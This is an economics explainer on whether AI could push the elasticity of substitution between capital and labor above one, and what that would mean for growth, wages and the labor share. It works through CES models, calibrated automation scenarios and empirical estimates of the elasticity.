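# Does AI substitute for human labor with an elasticity above one?

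## What the elasticity measures and what changes above one

The elasticity of substitution measures how readily producers replace one input with another when relative prices change. For capital and labor, it determines how an economy divides its income between owners and workers as machines accumulate, and whether accumulation alone can keep the economy growing. Capital here means every produced input other than labor, including the chips, software and robots that run artificial intelligence (AI). Most economists estimate that the capital-labor elasticity has so far been at or below one. A growing number of studies examine whether AI will push it above one, because several familiar facts about growth and income would then stop holding.

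Much of that literature goes back to a survey by the economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, *Economic growth under transformative AI* (2020). It collected the models in which AI changes long-run growth, wages or the labor share, which is the fraction of total income that goes to workers. Under the heading "imperfect substitution", it presented a higher elasticity as one of several routes to faster growth. The National Bureau of Economic Research version (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) kept that arrangement. In September 2025, Trammell and Korinek cut the paper to about half its length and moved substitution to the front. Their "central question" became whether and when AI will make capital so good a substitute for labor that capital can drive growth by itself. They reserve the term "transformative AI" for AI that does this.

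### The definition and the formula

Suppose the cost of machines falls by 1% relative to wages. If firms respond by raising the ratio of machines to workers by 2%, the elasticity of substitution (ε) is 2. If they raise it by only 0.5%, ε is 0.5. With ε at 2, firms use 2% more machines per worker at a 1% lower relative price, so spending on machines rises relative to spending on wages. It rises whenever ε is above one and falls whenever ε is below one.

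Trammell and Korinek use consumer goods to illustrate elasticities below and above one. Food and other goods are poor substitutes. When food was scarce, its price was so high that people spent a large share of their income on it, and that share fell as food became plentiful. Factory-made and handmade goods replace each other easily, so when the Industrial Revolution made factory goods abundant, people spent a larger share of their income on them. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, the lowest possible, because nobody buys extra left shoes when only left shoes get cheaper.

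Economists call two inputs gross complements if their elasticity is below one and gross substitutes if it is above one. Perfect substitutes replace each other at a fixed rate and have an infinite elasticity.

To get from the definition to the labor share takes a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into output. The usual choice has the same elasticity at every ratio of inputs, hence its name, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution or CES function:

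Y = [a(AK)^ρ + (1 − a)(BL)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, K is capital, L is labor, and a is a weight between zero and one. A is capital-augmenting technology, which has the same effect as adding capital, and B is labor-augmenting technology, which has the same effect as adding workers. The substitution parameter is ρ = (ε − 1)/ε, where ε is the elasticity. It is negative when ε is below one, zero when ε is one, and 1 for perfect substitutes. When ε = 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = (AK)^a(BL)^(1−a), in which labor always receives the fraction 1 − a of output.

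If markets are competitive, firms pay each input what one more unit of it adds to output. Working that out for labor, multiplying by the number of workers and dividing by Y gives

labor share = (1 − a)(BL)^ρ / [a(AK)^ρ + (1 − a)(BL)^ρ]

The ratio of capital income to labor income is then a/(1 − a) times (AK/BL)^ρ. When effective capital (AK) grows faster than effective labor (BL), capital's share of income rises if ρ is positive and falls if ρ is negative.

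### Which two inputs?

Writers on AI use "elasticity" for different pairs of inputs, and a value above one for one pair implies little about another. The formula above concerns all capital, including buildings, trucks and power lines, against all labor.

The elasticity between AI and labor is narrower than the one between capital and labor. It describes how far firms cut their use of workers when AI services get cheaper. Trammell and Korinek put spending on information-processing equipment at under 2% of American GDP. Because that category is so small, AI could replace some office workers very readily while capital in general still complemented labor. We therefore couldn't infer the economy-wide elasticity from a study that finds an elasticity of 3 for customer-service agents or translators.

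There is also an elasticity between tasks, which measures how well more of one task can make up for less of another. Faster invoicing, for example, does not make up for undelivered parcels. In the task-based model that Trammell and Korinek describe, output requires many tasks, and machines can do some of them. The elasticity between tasks is below one in this model, even though machines and people are perfect substitutes within any automated task. Machines can therefore substitute perfectly for people in some tasks and still complement human labor across the economy.

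### A tenfold increase in capital

To see how much the elasticity matters, suppose labor starts with 60% of income, the workforce and technology stay the same, and the capital stock grows tenfold. The CES formula, with the weight a set at 0.4 and all quantities measured relative to their starting values, gives the following results.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output (start = 1) | Labor share |
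|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 94% |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 2.51 | 60% |
| 2 | 3.48 | 32% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 4.60 | 13% |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the extra machines are mostly idle because there are too few workers to run them. Output could never exceed 1.67 times its starting level, however much capital the economy added, and nearly all the income goes to the scarce workers. At an elasticity of 2, the same machines more than triple output, and their owners receive two thirds of it. The labor share is a fraction of output, so total wages can rise even when it falls. In that row, workers receive 32% of 3.48, or about 1.12, compared with 0.60 at the start, so total wages nearly double.

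### From accumulation to growth

Trammell and Korinek describe labor and capital today as at least weakly gross complements. Labor is the bottleneck because capital accumulates as output grows, while labor does not. Growth in output per person in rich countries has therefore depended on labor-augmenting technology as well as capital accumulation. This technology has advanced at about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution, and inventors have tended to develop it because relieving the bottleneck is most profitable. Capital keeps pace with the effective workforce, and the shares of income going to labor and capital stay roughly constant.

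The argument for a break with this pattern comes from the Yale economist William Nordhaus. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, a draft of the article that became Nordhaus (2021), starts from a standard piece of growth accounting:

growth of output = capital share × (growth of A + growth of K) + labor share × growth of L

He assumes that all technical progress is capital-augmenting and rapid, as in computing. If the elasticity is below one, the capital share falls towards zero as effective capital becomes more abundant. The first term disappears, and output eventually grows only as fast as the workforce. If the elasticity is one, the shares stay constant and growth settles at a constant rate. If it is above one, the capital share rises towards 100%, and the first term comes to dominate growth.

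Trammell and Korinek divide the case of an elasticity above one into two steps. In the first, AI permanently raises the elasticity between capital and labor above one, and nothing else changes. As capital grows, the labor term in the CES formula matters less and less, and output tends towards a fixed multiple of the capital stock, called the long-run product of capital. Because a constant fraction of output goes into new machines and each new machine yields as much as the last, the capital stock can grow at a steady percentage rate without more workers or better technology. Growth moves from the slower to the faster of two rates, the rate of labor-augmenting progress and the rate at which saving can build up capital.

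The second step adds rising capital-augmenting technology, A. When capital and labor are perfect substitutes, Trammell and Korinek interpret A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If A is constant, growth is exponential, but if A rises, the growth rate rises too, so the number of machines might double in one year and triple in the next. Inventors also have a new reason to improve A, because labor no longer limits output and there is far more capital than labor to make efficient.

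Nordhaus ran a simulation to check whether the acceleration would come only in the very distant future. He held the workforce constant, let capital-augmenting technology improve by 10% a year and set the elasticity at 1.25. The growth rate looks almost normal for decades. It passes 20% a year at about the time capital's share of income passes 80%, and after about 70 years it exceeds the range of his chart. Nordhaus notes that slower growth of effective capital would greatly delay the acceleration. The result depends as much on the 10% improvement rate as on the elasticity, and 10% a year across all of an economy's relevant capital is a strong assumption.

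### Why passing one is not enough

Trammell and Korinek leave depreciation, the wearing out of machines, out of most of their early models for simplicity. They say in a footnote that if it is included, an elasticity of one may no longer be enough for capital accumulation to sustain growth. Some values above one are not enough either. With technology and the workforce fixed, capital can grow without limit only if the saving rate times the long-run product of capital exceeds the depreciation rate. Otherwise, replacing worn-out machines eventually absorbs all saving.

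To illustrate the condition with rough numbers, suppose an economy saves 25% of its output, produces a third of the value of its capital each year, and loses 5% of that capital to depreciation. Labor again starts with 60% of income, and AI raises the elasticity to 2. The long-run product of capital is then one third times 0.4 (capital's weight) raised to the power 1/ρ. Since 1/ρ is 2, this is one third of 0.16, or 5.3% a year. Saving a quarter of this adds 1.3% a year to a very large capital stock, less than the 5% lost to depreciation.

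This economy's capital stock therefore levels off at about 2.6 times its starting level, and its output at about 1.5 times. Labor's share of national income settles at 48%, down 12 percentage points. For capital to keep accumulating indefinitely, its productivity (the A in the formula) would have to rise about 3.75-fold. Even if capital and labor were perfect substitutes, it would have to rise 1.5-fold.

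If A keeps improving, the condition is eventually met. A 3.75-fold rise takes about 14 years at Nordhaus's 10% a year and about 67 years at 2%. In an economy like this one, self-sustaining growth therefore depends on Nordhaus's second step, which also speeds up the first.

### Does the labor share have to go to zero?

Under the CES formula, the labor share approaches zero if the elasticity stays above one and effective capital grows without limit relative to labor. Either condition can fail, and a single formula may not describe the whole economy.

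Trammell and Korinek give an exception of the last kind. Suppose machines can build machines without human help, but consumer goods still need people, and the production function for consumer goods is Cobb-Douglas. Capital then grows rapidly on its own. Consumption grows more slowly but still fast, at capital's growth rate times its exponent in the production function, and the labor share stays constant. If the elasticity in consumer goods were below one, labor would continue to limit consumption, and if it were above one, the labor share would fall. Trammell and Korinek set the case aside because it depends on an elasticity of exactly one. The assumption that only consumer goods need people is more plausible, since few buyers care whether a person helped make a machine tool.

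Many people care whether a person is singing or looking after their children. Korinek conjectures that demand for humans may outlast full automation in childcare, sport, the arts, religious services and the oversight of AI itself. Trammell examines how far such demand could hold up the labor share in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. He imagines consumers who can get at most 10 units of satisfaction from machine-made goods and at most 1 from human performances. Although this taste for human performances is mild, the labor share in the example rises towards 100% as machine-made goods multiply. Once people have enough of those goods, each further doubling cuts the value of one more unit by over half, so total spending on them shrinks relative to spending on the performers, whose number is fixed. The elasticity between capital and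 labor in consumption therefore drops below one as capital becomes abundant. This could happen even if the elasticity is above one at today's ratio of machines to people.

Trammell nonetheless expects human services only to slow the fall. Other things that stay scarce, such as natural beaches and patented products, will compete for the same money. Human services also take time to enjoy, and people give up more by spending that time as the alternatives improve. His best argument is that capable machines would keep inventing new things for machines to make, so people would not tire of what capital produces as they might tire of a single good. He draws an analogy to Coca-Cola's original drink, which fell from over half of American soda sales in 1940 to under a fifth now because rivals kept inventing other sodas, even though its maker could choose how much to sell. The argument is only by analogy,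 and Trammell grants that people may go on preferring human athletes and chess players at any price. But the wage bill of the whole American arts, entertainment and recreation sector is under 0.6% of GDP, so demand for human performance would have to grow enormously to replace what labor earns elsewhere.

Another objection is that capital may not grow without limit. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (December 2025) argued that full automation would eventually raise capital's share of income to 100%, and that only a heavy, progressive, worldwide tax on capital could then contain inequality. Replying in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) finds it plausible that AI will raise the elasticity above one and that capital's share will then rise, but he denies that the share has to reach 100%.

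His argument depends on the supply of savings. People invest in machines only if the return covers depreciation and also compensates them for waiting, which he puts at 3 to 5% a year. For capital to accumulate forever, the return on one more machine has to stay above that required return however large the capital stock becomes. Fast progress in AI raises the required return, because this year's chips lose value when next year's are better. If depreciation and obsolescence total 30% a year and investors want 3% for waiting, they need a return of 33%. In the numerical example above, the long-run product of capital was 5.3%, so productivity would have to rise about sixfold to reach 33%. If returns fall below the required level, accumulation stops, perhaps with capital taking 70 or 80% of income and labor the rest.

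Albrecht is right that Trammell and Patel moved from easy substitution to the endpoint without showing that returns would stay high enough. They too expected depreciation to rise, but they used this only to argue that capital would become harder to tax. Albrecht's 33% hurdle is still a weak barrier in the long run. Machines become obsolete that fast only while new ones keep getting much better or cheaper, and the same improvement raises what a dollar of investment can produce, year after year, while the hurdle stays the same. If progress stops, so does obsolescence, and the hurdle falls to physical wear plus impatience. Scarce land or energy would be a more durable obstacle to growth, but it would not necessarily preserve labor's share of income. In the case Trammell and Korinek describe, a fixed factor (an input whose supply cannot grow) complements everything else, and its owners end up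 with nearly all the income as effective machinery multiplies.

Trammell's later Forethought essay also points out that a labor share that levelled off below 5% would have much the same consequences for inheritance and the concentration of influence as one that went to zero. This answers Albrecht only if the share settles very low. If labor's share settled at 20 or 30% of income, the economy would still have wages to tax and reasons to train workers. Whether it settled there would depend on how far capital productivity rose before progress slowed.

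## When wages rise or fall, and how automation can change the elasticity

An elasticity above one can shrink labor's share of income without lowering wages. If capital and labor are the only inputs, and doubling both doubles output (constant returns to scale), more capital raises the wage at every finite elasticity. If they are perfect substitutes, more capital leaves the wage unchanged.

The reason is that each machine earns what one more machine would add to output. If that amount falls as machines multiply, the owners of all the existing machines earn less on each of them. Capital and labor together receive the whole of output, so whatever those owners lose goes to workers. Trammell and Korinek derive the general result, which in symbols is

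dw/dK = −(K/L) × dr/dK

where w is the wage and r is the return on a unit of capital. Since r falls or stays the same as K grows, w rises or stays the same.

The arrival of humanoid robots can be compared to immigration. If immigrants have the same mix of skills as natives, wages return to their original level once the capital stock has caught up with the larger population. If the mix differs, natives as a group gain, although those in the occupations where immigrants are strongest may lose. Translators' pay, for example, could fall while the average wage rises.

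The earlier example of a tenfold increase in capital shows the sizes involved. The last column extends it to a hundredfold increase.

| Elasticity of substitution | Wage with 10 times the capital (start = 1) | Wage with 100 times the capital |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.44 | 2.74 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 2.51 | 6.31 |
| 2 | 1.86 | 4.60 |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Workers gain less from the first tenfold increase at an elasticity of 2 than at 0.5, but much more from the second. At 0.5, the wage can never exceed 2.78 times its starting level because output has a ceiling.

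### The second threshold

More capital can lower wages when production also needs a fixed factor, such as land. Trammell and Korinek combine land with a bundle of capital and labor, X, in a Cobb-Douglas function, so land always receives the same share of income, s. The bundle follows the CES formula with elasticity ε.

Extra capital now affects the wage in two ways. It makes labor scarcer relative to machines, which multiplies the wage by X^(1/ε). It also crowds more capital and labor onto the same land, so each unit of the bundle adds less, which multiplies the wage by X^(−s). The wage is therefore proportional to

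X^(1/ε − s)

and more capital lowers it only if ε is greater than 1/s.

Natural resources earn less than 5% of income, so on that measure the threshold is at least 20. With s at 5%, the wage in the tenfold example would still rise to 1.75 times its starting level at an elasticity of 2, but it would fall by about 7% with perfect substitutes. If resources were harder to replace than the Cobb-Douglas form assumes, their share would grow as the number of machines increased, and the threshold would fall.

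The same formula gives a threshold of only about 3 in the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026). That model holds physical capital fixed (buildings, vehicles and ordinary machinery), which earns 33% of income, and 1/0.33 is 3.03. Its elasticity is also narrower, covering only substitution between labor and AI capital. The two thresholds suit different spans of time, because nobody can make more land but firms can build more offices and power lines. Once firms have built enough to bring the return on physical capital back to its old level, the second effect disappears, and more AI capital again raises the wage at any finite elasticity.

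Yango sets the elasticity at 2 and calls a value above 3 empirically implausible. That judgment relies on estimates for capital in general, and Yango acknowledges that direct estimates for labor and AI are scarce. The elasticity for AI may be much higher than for capital as a whole, so a few years of falling wages are harder to rule out than those estimates suggest.

Better machines can lower wages even without a fixed factor. In another of Trammell and Korinek's examples, owners can use capital either as equipment that helps workers or as robots that work alone. When robots become more efficient, owners move capital out of equipment, which leaves less equipment for each worker. If equipment has an exponent of one third in the production function, doubling robot efficiency cuts the wage by about 29%, unless labor-augmenting technology improves in the meantime. Adding more capital of both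 kinds without changing the technology would not lower the wage.

### How automation changes the elasticity

Task-based models show how automation can change the elasticity between capital and labor, even if the tasks themselves remain complements.

As long as capital is plentiful in such a model, firms put every worker on tasks that machines cannot do. The elasticity between capital and labor then equals the elasticity between tasks, which is below one. Automating another task spreads capital over more tasks and concentrates labor on fewer. When the number of human-only tasks halves, each remaining one gets twice as much labor. Trammell and Korinek point out that this automation works like labor-augmenting technology, so it initially raises wages.

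Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, work out when this stops. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can perform every task people can.) They assume that a unit of capital does as much in an automated task as a unit of labor. It then stops when the automated fraction of tasks reaches K/(K + L), where K is capital and L is labor. That fraction is half when capital and labor are equal, and about 91% when there is ten times as much capital as labor. Past this point, there is too little work that only people can do to occupy all workers, so some return to automated tasks and compete with machines. An extra worker and an extra machine then add the same amount to output, which makes them perfect substitutes at the margin.

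The point at which wages start to fall does not depend on how easily one task substitutes for another. In one illustration, Korinek and Suh assume an economy with ten times as much capital as labor and an elasticity of 0.2 between tasks. The wage rises almost sevenfold until machines can do a little over 80% of tasks, then falls by about 85% by the time they can do 91%. The elasticity between tasks stays at 0.2 throughout, while the elasticity between capital and labor goes from 0.2 to infinity.

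More capital moves the turning point further away, so Korinek and Suh describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and capital accumulation. If machines can do every task, accumulating more capital does not make labor scarce again.

One objection is that economies keep creating new tasks. Trammell and Korinek accept that this matters for forecasts, because lists of today's tasks may greatly understate how far off full automation is when new and often harder work keeps appearing. Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs recombine old elementary tasks. Prompt engineering, for instance, involves deciding what output one wants, writing an instruction, reading the result and judging it. Machines that matched every underlying human ability could also do the new jobs. This is a good answer about the endpoint, but it doesn't help predict when machines will reach it.

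#### Substitution that waits for high wages

The elasticity can also change without any advance in what machines can do. In Trammell and Korinek's robot-cost model, firms could from the start build robots that do all human work, but the robots are too expensive, so firms put all their capital into equipment, which they combine with labor in a Cobb-Douglas function. General technical progress raises wages while the cost of a robot stays the same, until a robot is worth building.

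If equipment earns a third of income, firms start to build robots once capital per worker exceeds half the cost of a robot that can replace one worker. For a $1 million robot, the threshold is $500,000 of capital per worker. From then on, capital and labor are perfect substitutes at the margin, and accumulating more capital no longer raises wages. Technical progress can still raise them, and wages fall only if robots improve more than three times as fast as productivity in general.

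With perfect data, an economist would measure an elasticity of exactly one before the switch and infinity after it. An elasticity estimated from past data therefore may not hold for wages, machine prices and capital stocks outside the range of that data. In this model, the price of a worker-equivalent robot relative to capital per worker would give better warning of the change than any past elasticity.

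### Three calibrated models

To calculate growth rates and wages from these mechanisms, economists have to choose an elasticity between tasks and a speed of automation. Besides Korinek and Suh, two groups have done this in detail. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) fits a model to American data since 1950 and simulates it forward. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI developer Anthropic's research institute, sets out three scenarios up to 2030 without assigning them probabilities.

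| Model and scenario | Elasticity between tasks | Speed of automation | Growth of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Suh, AGI scenarios | Below one (0.5 and 0.2 in the illustrations) | All tasks within 20 or 5 years | About ten times the usual rate |
| Jones and Tonetti, past patterns continue | 0.3 | 1.7% of remaining human tasks a year at first | 2.5% a year by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, whole economy like computers | 0.3 | 4% of remaining human tasks a year at first | Nearly 10% a year by 2040 |
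| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | 0.5 | Over 8% of remaining human tasks a year, 2026 to 2030 | 15.4% a year by 2030 |

All three models have an elasticity between tasks well below one, so the very wide range in the last column comes mainly from differences in the speed of automation.

Korinek and Suh also simulate a business-as-usual case, in which a constant fraction of the remaining tasks becomes automatable each year. Output and wages then rise indefinitely at about the pace of the past century. In both AGI scenarios, wages rise and then collapse as the economy approaches full automation. In a fourth scenario, a burst of automation is followed by a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages collapse during the burst but recover once enough capital has accumulated to make labor scarce again.

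Trammell and Korinek consider the initial rise in wages robust, but they question how far wages would fall afterwards. Past data on output, capital and labor cannot show how much a person would produce relative to a machine in a fully automated economy. Different assumptions about that relative output fit the historical record equally well but imply different final wages. Korinek and Suh find that if automation also speeds up innovation, wages can rise along with the return on capital.

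#### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti call tasks "weak links" because the scarcest task limits total output, however well the others go. They set the elasticity between tasks at 0.3, arguing that it must be lower than the elasticity between capital and labor, which most estimates put below one. When capital gets cheaper, firms use more of it in the tasks it already does and also give it new tasks. Estimates for capital and labor include both responses, while the elasticity between tasks includes only the first. Jones and Tonetti add that computers' share of business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% even as computing power grew enormously, as one would expect if computers and other inputs were complements.

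To see how strong the weak links are, they suppose that AI becomes infinitely productive at cognitive tasks worth a third of GDP. Output rises by only 18% if the elasticity is 0.3 and by 50% if it is 0.5. At 0.75 it more than triples, and at one it becomes infinite. The true gain would be larger, because the calculation holds the output of every other task constant and so leaves out whatever the displaced workers could produce elsewhere.

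In the full simulation, automation also speeds up the discovery of ideas, which leads to more automation. If past patterns continue, incomes in 2060 are just 13% above their previous trend. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and incomes mathematically become infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

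The labor share in the slower simulation depends on how many of the last few tasks machines can take over. If machines can eventually do everything, the labor share falls to zero. If 3% of tasks always need people, it rises towards 100%, because machine output becomes abundant and human work limits total output. If the fraction of tasks that need people shrinks forever without reaching zero, labor keeps a little under two thirds of income. Growth is almost the same in all three cases for about 75 years, so we might not be able to tell from decades of growth figures which case we are in.

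The weakest part of the exercise is its measure of past automation. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT estimate which tasks machines did in each year. These estimates imply that machines in the private business sector have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. If the true rate of automation was half the estimated rate, the minimum gap falls to 0.1 points a year. The historical evidence for the slow simulation is therefore weaker than its calibration suggests.

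#### A falling labor share with complementary tasks

In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI performs 30% of the economy's tasks by 2030, 90% of them without a worker. Labor's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, even though the elasticity of substitution between tasks is only 0.5. When a machine takes over a task, the whole wage bill for that task goes to the owners of capital, even if the cost saving is small. In this scenario, machines take over tasks that accounted for 27% of wages, which by itself would lower the labor share by about 16 percentage points. A falling labor share could therefore result from automation even if tasks have not become easier to substitute for one another.

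GDP in 2030 is 32% higher than it would have been without AI, and the average wage is 9.7% higher. Pay in cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work, is 11.5% lower, while pay in all other occupations is 33.6% higher because labor there has become relatively scarce. Unemployment reaches 11.9%, so total labor income is only 0.5% higher, while income from capital is 81% higher.

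These wage results depend heavily on how easily the economy can add capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3% for every 1% rise in the rental price of capital. If it grew by only 1%, the average wage in the extreme scenario would be 9.2% lower than without AI. If the economy could add any amount of capital at an unchanged price, the average wage would be 30.1% higher. The elasticity between tasks is 0.5 in all three cases.

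## Estimates from past data on capital and labor

Economists have published thousands of estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor since 1961, and about a fifth are above one. The estimates differ largely because economists can observe wages, machine prices and the quantity of each input, but not how fast technology makes each input more productive.

### Separating prices from technology

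If firms minimize their costs in competitive markets, the CES formula implies

log(K/L) = constant + ε × log(w/r) + (ε − 1) × log(A/B)

where w is the wage and r is the rental price of capital, the yearly cost of using one unit of it. If A/B, the ratio of capital-augmenting to labor-augmenting technology, stayed constant, an economist could plot capital per worker against the relative price and read ε off the slope. Some studies use only half of this relationship. They compare output per worker with the wage, or output per unit of capital with the rental price.

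In practice, A/B changes, and researchers don't observe it. Labor-augmenting progress also tends to raise wages, so the estimated slope combines firms' response to prices with the effect of technology.

A rising capital share is ambiguous for the same reason. Suppose that over 40 years capital per worker grows by 50% and its share of income rises from 40% to 44%. These figures imply an elasticity of about 1.7 if technology favored neither input. But they fit an elasticity of 0.5 equally well if labor-augmenting technology improved 1.4% a year faster than capital-augmenting technology. In that case, effective labor grew faster than effective capital, and capital's share rose because capital had become relatively scarcer. Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez proved in 1978 that for any elasticity, some path of technology reproduces the same data.

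Whether an estimate falls above or below one can depend on what it assumes about technology. Raval (2019), in *What's Wrong with Capital in the Twenty-First Century's Model?*, estimated the elasticity for American manufacturing from 1970 to 2010. He got 1.9 when he assumed that technology favored neither input, 0.56 when he let the relative efficiency of the two inputs change at a constant rate, and 0.69 when he let that rate vary. The lower estimates are much less precise, with a 95% confidence interval around 0.56 that runs from 0.05 to 1.07. They may also miss some long-run substitution, because accounting for a trend leaves only short-run swings in wages, and firms cannot replace their equipment in a year or two. However, Chirinko and Mallick isolated long-run movements in the cost of capital across American industries and still found an elasticity of only 0.40 to 0.65.

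### Two meta-analyses

Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020), in *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, combined 2,419 estimates from 77 studies published between 1961 and 2017. They put the long-run elasticity for the whole US economy between 0.45 and 0.87 and consistently rejected a value of one. Differences in how the studies modeled technology explained most of the variation among the estimates.

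Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies covering more than 100 countries, and coded 71 features of the data, methods and publications behind them. The mean elasticity is 0.9 if every study counts equally, and 0.3 after three corrections. The uncorrected mean is close enough to one to seem to justify the Cobb-Douglas function.

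The largest correction is for publication bias. Theory rules out a negative elasticity, so researchers who get one usually try another specification. Noisy data produce estimates that are far too high just as often, but those look plausible and get published. Gechert and colleagues estimate that positive results are six times as likely to be published as negative ones. Without such selection, an estimate's size should be unrelated to its standard error. In this literature the less precise estimates are higher, and extrapolating to a standard error of zero gives a mean of about 0.5. Other correction methods give between 0.3 and 0.55.

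The second correction removes comparisons between countries. Countries with high wages may have more efficient workers, which can push the estimate up, and studies that compare industries find elasticities about 0.2 lower. The third correction concerns studies that use only the relationship between wages and output per worker. Their estimates are almost 0.3 higher than those from studies that use the rental price of capital. When researchers estimate both relationships together, the result is close to the one from the rental price of capital alone, so Gechert and colleagues treat that relationship as more informative.

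They grant that "best practice" is subjective. To show how much this subjectivity matters, they calculated what an ideal study would find, then changed one preference at a time.

| Version of the ideal study | Elasticity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Best practice | 0.30 | −0.01 to 0.60 |
| Country data instead of industry data | 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.81 |
| Quarterly data | 0.42 | 0.08 to 0.76 |
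| Short-run responses only | −0.11 | −0.38 to 0.15 |

The preference for industry data is debatable here, because comparisons between industries leave out spending that moves from labor-intensive to capital-intensive industries. An economist who rejected both the second and the third correction would get an estimate of roughly 0.8, with a margin of error that would probably include one. The figure of 0.3 therefore depends heavily on contestable choices, much more so than the conclusion that the average is below one.

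The two meta-analyses also differ on how much assumptions about technology affect the estimates. Gechert and colleagues find little systematic effect, whereas Knoblach and colleagues find that these assumptions matter most, as they did in Raval's manufacturing data. Averaging the estimates cannot settle this, because a meta-analysis can correct only for problems that were dealt with in at least one of its studies.

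### Building up from individual plants

*Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2021) compares American manufacturing plants at a single point in time, which avoids assumptions about how technology changes over the years.

They first estimated how individual plants respond to wages. Some parts of the United States have had higher wages than others for decades, so plants there have had time to adapt. Comparing plants across these places gives an elasticity of about 0.5. The comparison assumes that local wages are unrelated to how efficiently each plant uses labor. Raval checked this using only wage differences that came from local demand and got a similar estimate.

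An economy can also substitute capital for labor without any plant changing its methods. When wages rise, highly automated plants gain a cost advantage, cut their relative prices and win customers from the others. In the simplest version of the model, the aggregate elasticity is

(1 − φ) × plant-level elasticity + φ × elasticity of demand

The elasticity of demand is the percentage of sales a plant loses when it raises its price by 1%. The weight φ is zero if all plants are equally capital-intensive and one if some use only capital and the rest only labor. If the elasticity of demand were 4, a plant-level elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and a weight of 0.06 would give an aggregate elasticity of substitution of 0.7.

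Oberfield and Raval estimate that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 0.5 to 0.7 for American manufacturing as a whole, with a slight decline since the 1970s. In a 2014 version of the paper, they estimated it at about 0.7 and concluded that changes in wages and capital costs alone could not explain the fall in labor's share. Capital intensity varies far more among Indian plants, and this difference alone raises the aggregate elasticity to 1.1 when the plant-level and demand elasticities are kept at their American values.

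The Indian figure suggests another way AI could raise the elasticity. If some firms became almost fully automated while their competitors still relied on people, φ would rise, and the aggregate elasticity could exceed one as customers switched suppliers. However, the American estimate covers only manufacturing, and many of the jobs most exposed to AI are in services.

### The case for a value above one

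Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* that the elasticity has long been above one. His main evidence, from work with Gabriel Zucman, was that between 1970 and 2010 the ratio of capital to income rose in all eight rich economies they studied, and capital's share of income rose on average. A 1% rise in the capital-output ratio changes capital's share by 1 − 1/ε percent, where ε is the elasticity, so the share rises only if ε is above one. Piketty put the elasticity at 1.3 to 1.6. Raval estimated the same relationship by regression, using data for France, Germany, Britain and the United States going back to 1910, and got 1.34. Such long series have the advantage of covering enough time for firms to replace their equipment and change their methods.

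Karabarbounis and Neiman (2014) estimated an elasticity of 1.25 by comparing countries where the price of investment goods fell at different rates. If capital and labor are gross substitutes, the labor share should fall most where that price fell most. They attributed much of the worldwide fall in the labor share to cheaper capital. Their comparison also captures long-run responses, but it assumes that capital-augmenting technology did not improve faster in the countries where prices fell faster. Raval adds that most countries import nearly all their capital goods. Prices may therefore have fallen because a country opened to trade, which can lower the labor share in other ways, such as by moving labor-intensive production abroad. Glover and Short, using similar data, argued that omitted variables had biased the estimate upwards, and their own estimates are below one.

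#### Depreciation, prices and housing

Rognlie (2014), in *A note on Piketty and diminishing returns to capital*, pointed out that Piketty measured income after depreciation (net), while nearly all other estimates use income before it (gross). Suppose a machine returns 10% a year before depreciation and loses 5% of its value to wear. If the gross return falls to 9%, gross income drops by a tenth, but net income drops by a fifth, from 5% to 4%. More capital therefore reduces net returns proportionally faster than gross returns. By Rognlie's calculation, Piketty's net elasticity of 1.5 corresponds to a gross elasticity of about 2.3. Only one of 31 sources in a survey of the literature reported a value of 2 or more.

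The same arithmetic applies to forecasts about AI. Rognlie calculates that with an elasticity of 1.5 before depreciation, doubling the ratio of capital to net income would slightly lower capital's share of net income. So if this elasticity were only a little above one, accumulating capital would not raise the share of income that owners can spend without running down their capital.

Rognlie also criticized Piketty and Zucman for valuing capital at market prices, when the formula requires its quantity. If the price of a building rises by 10%, its rent must also rise by about 10% to justify the price. Measured capital and capital income then rise together, whatever the elasticity. The ratio of wealth to yearly income in the eight countries rose by an average of 223 percentage points, but by only 35 after Rognlie removed capital gains.

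Housing accounted for about 80% of the rise in the capital-income ratio and more than all of the rise in capital's share of income. Housing's share grew by 3.4 percentage points, while the share of all other capital fell by 1.9. People also cut their use of housing relatively little when it becomes more expensive, so housing probably doesn't make capital in general a good substitute for labor. These points remove most of the support for Piketty's estimate. They don't establish a particular value below one, because prices and technology can bias estimates of the elasticity downward as easily as upward.

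#### Arguments from the history of growth

Trammell and Patel argue more broadly that capital and labor were complements in the past. Among countries with similar technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Capital's share has also stayed between 20 and 40% in rich countries, which would be a coincidence if accumulation had been pushing it up all along. But an elasticity of exactly one would explain stable shares just as well, so their stability is evidence mainly against values well above one.

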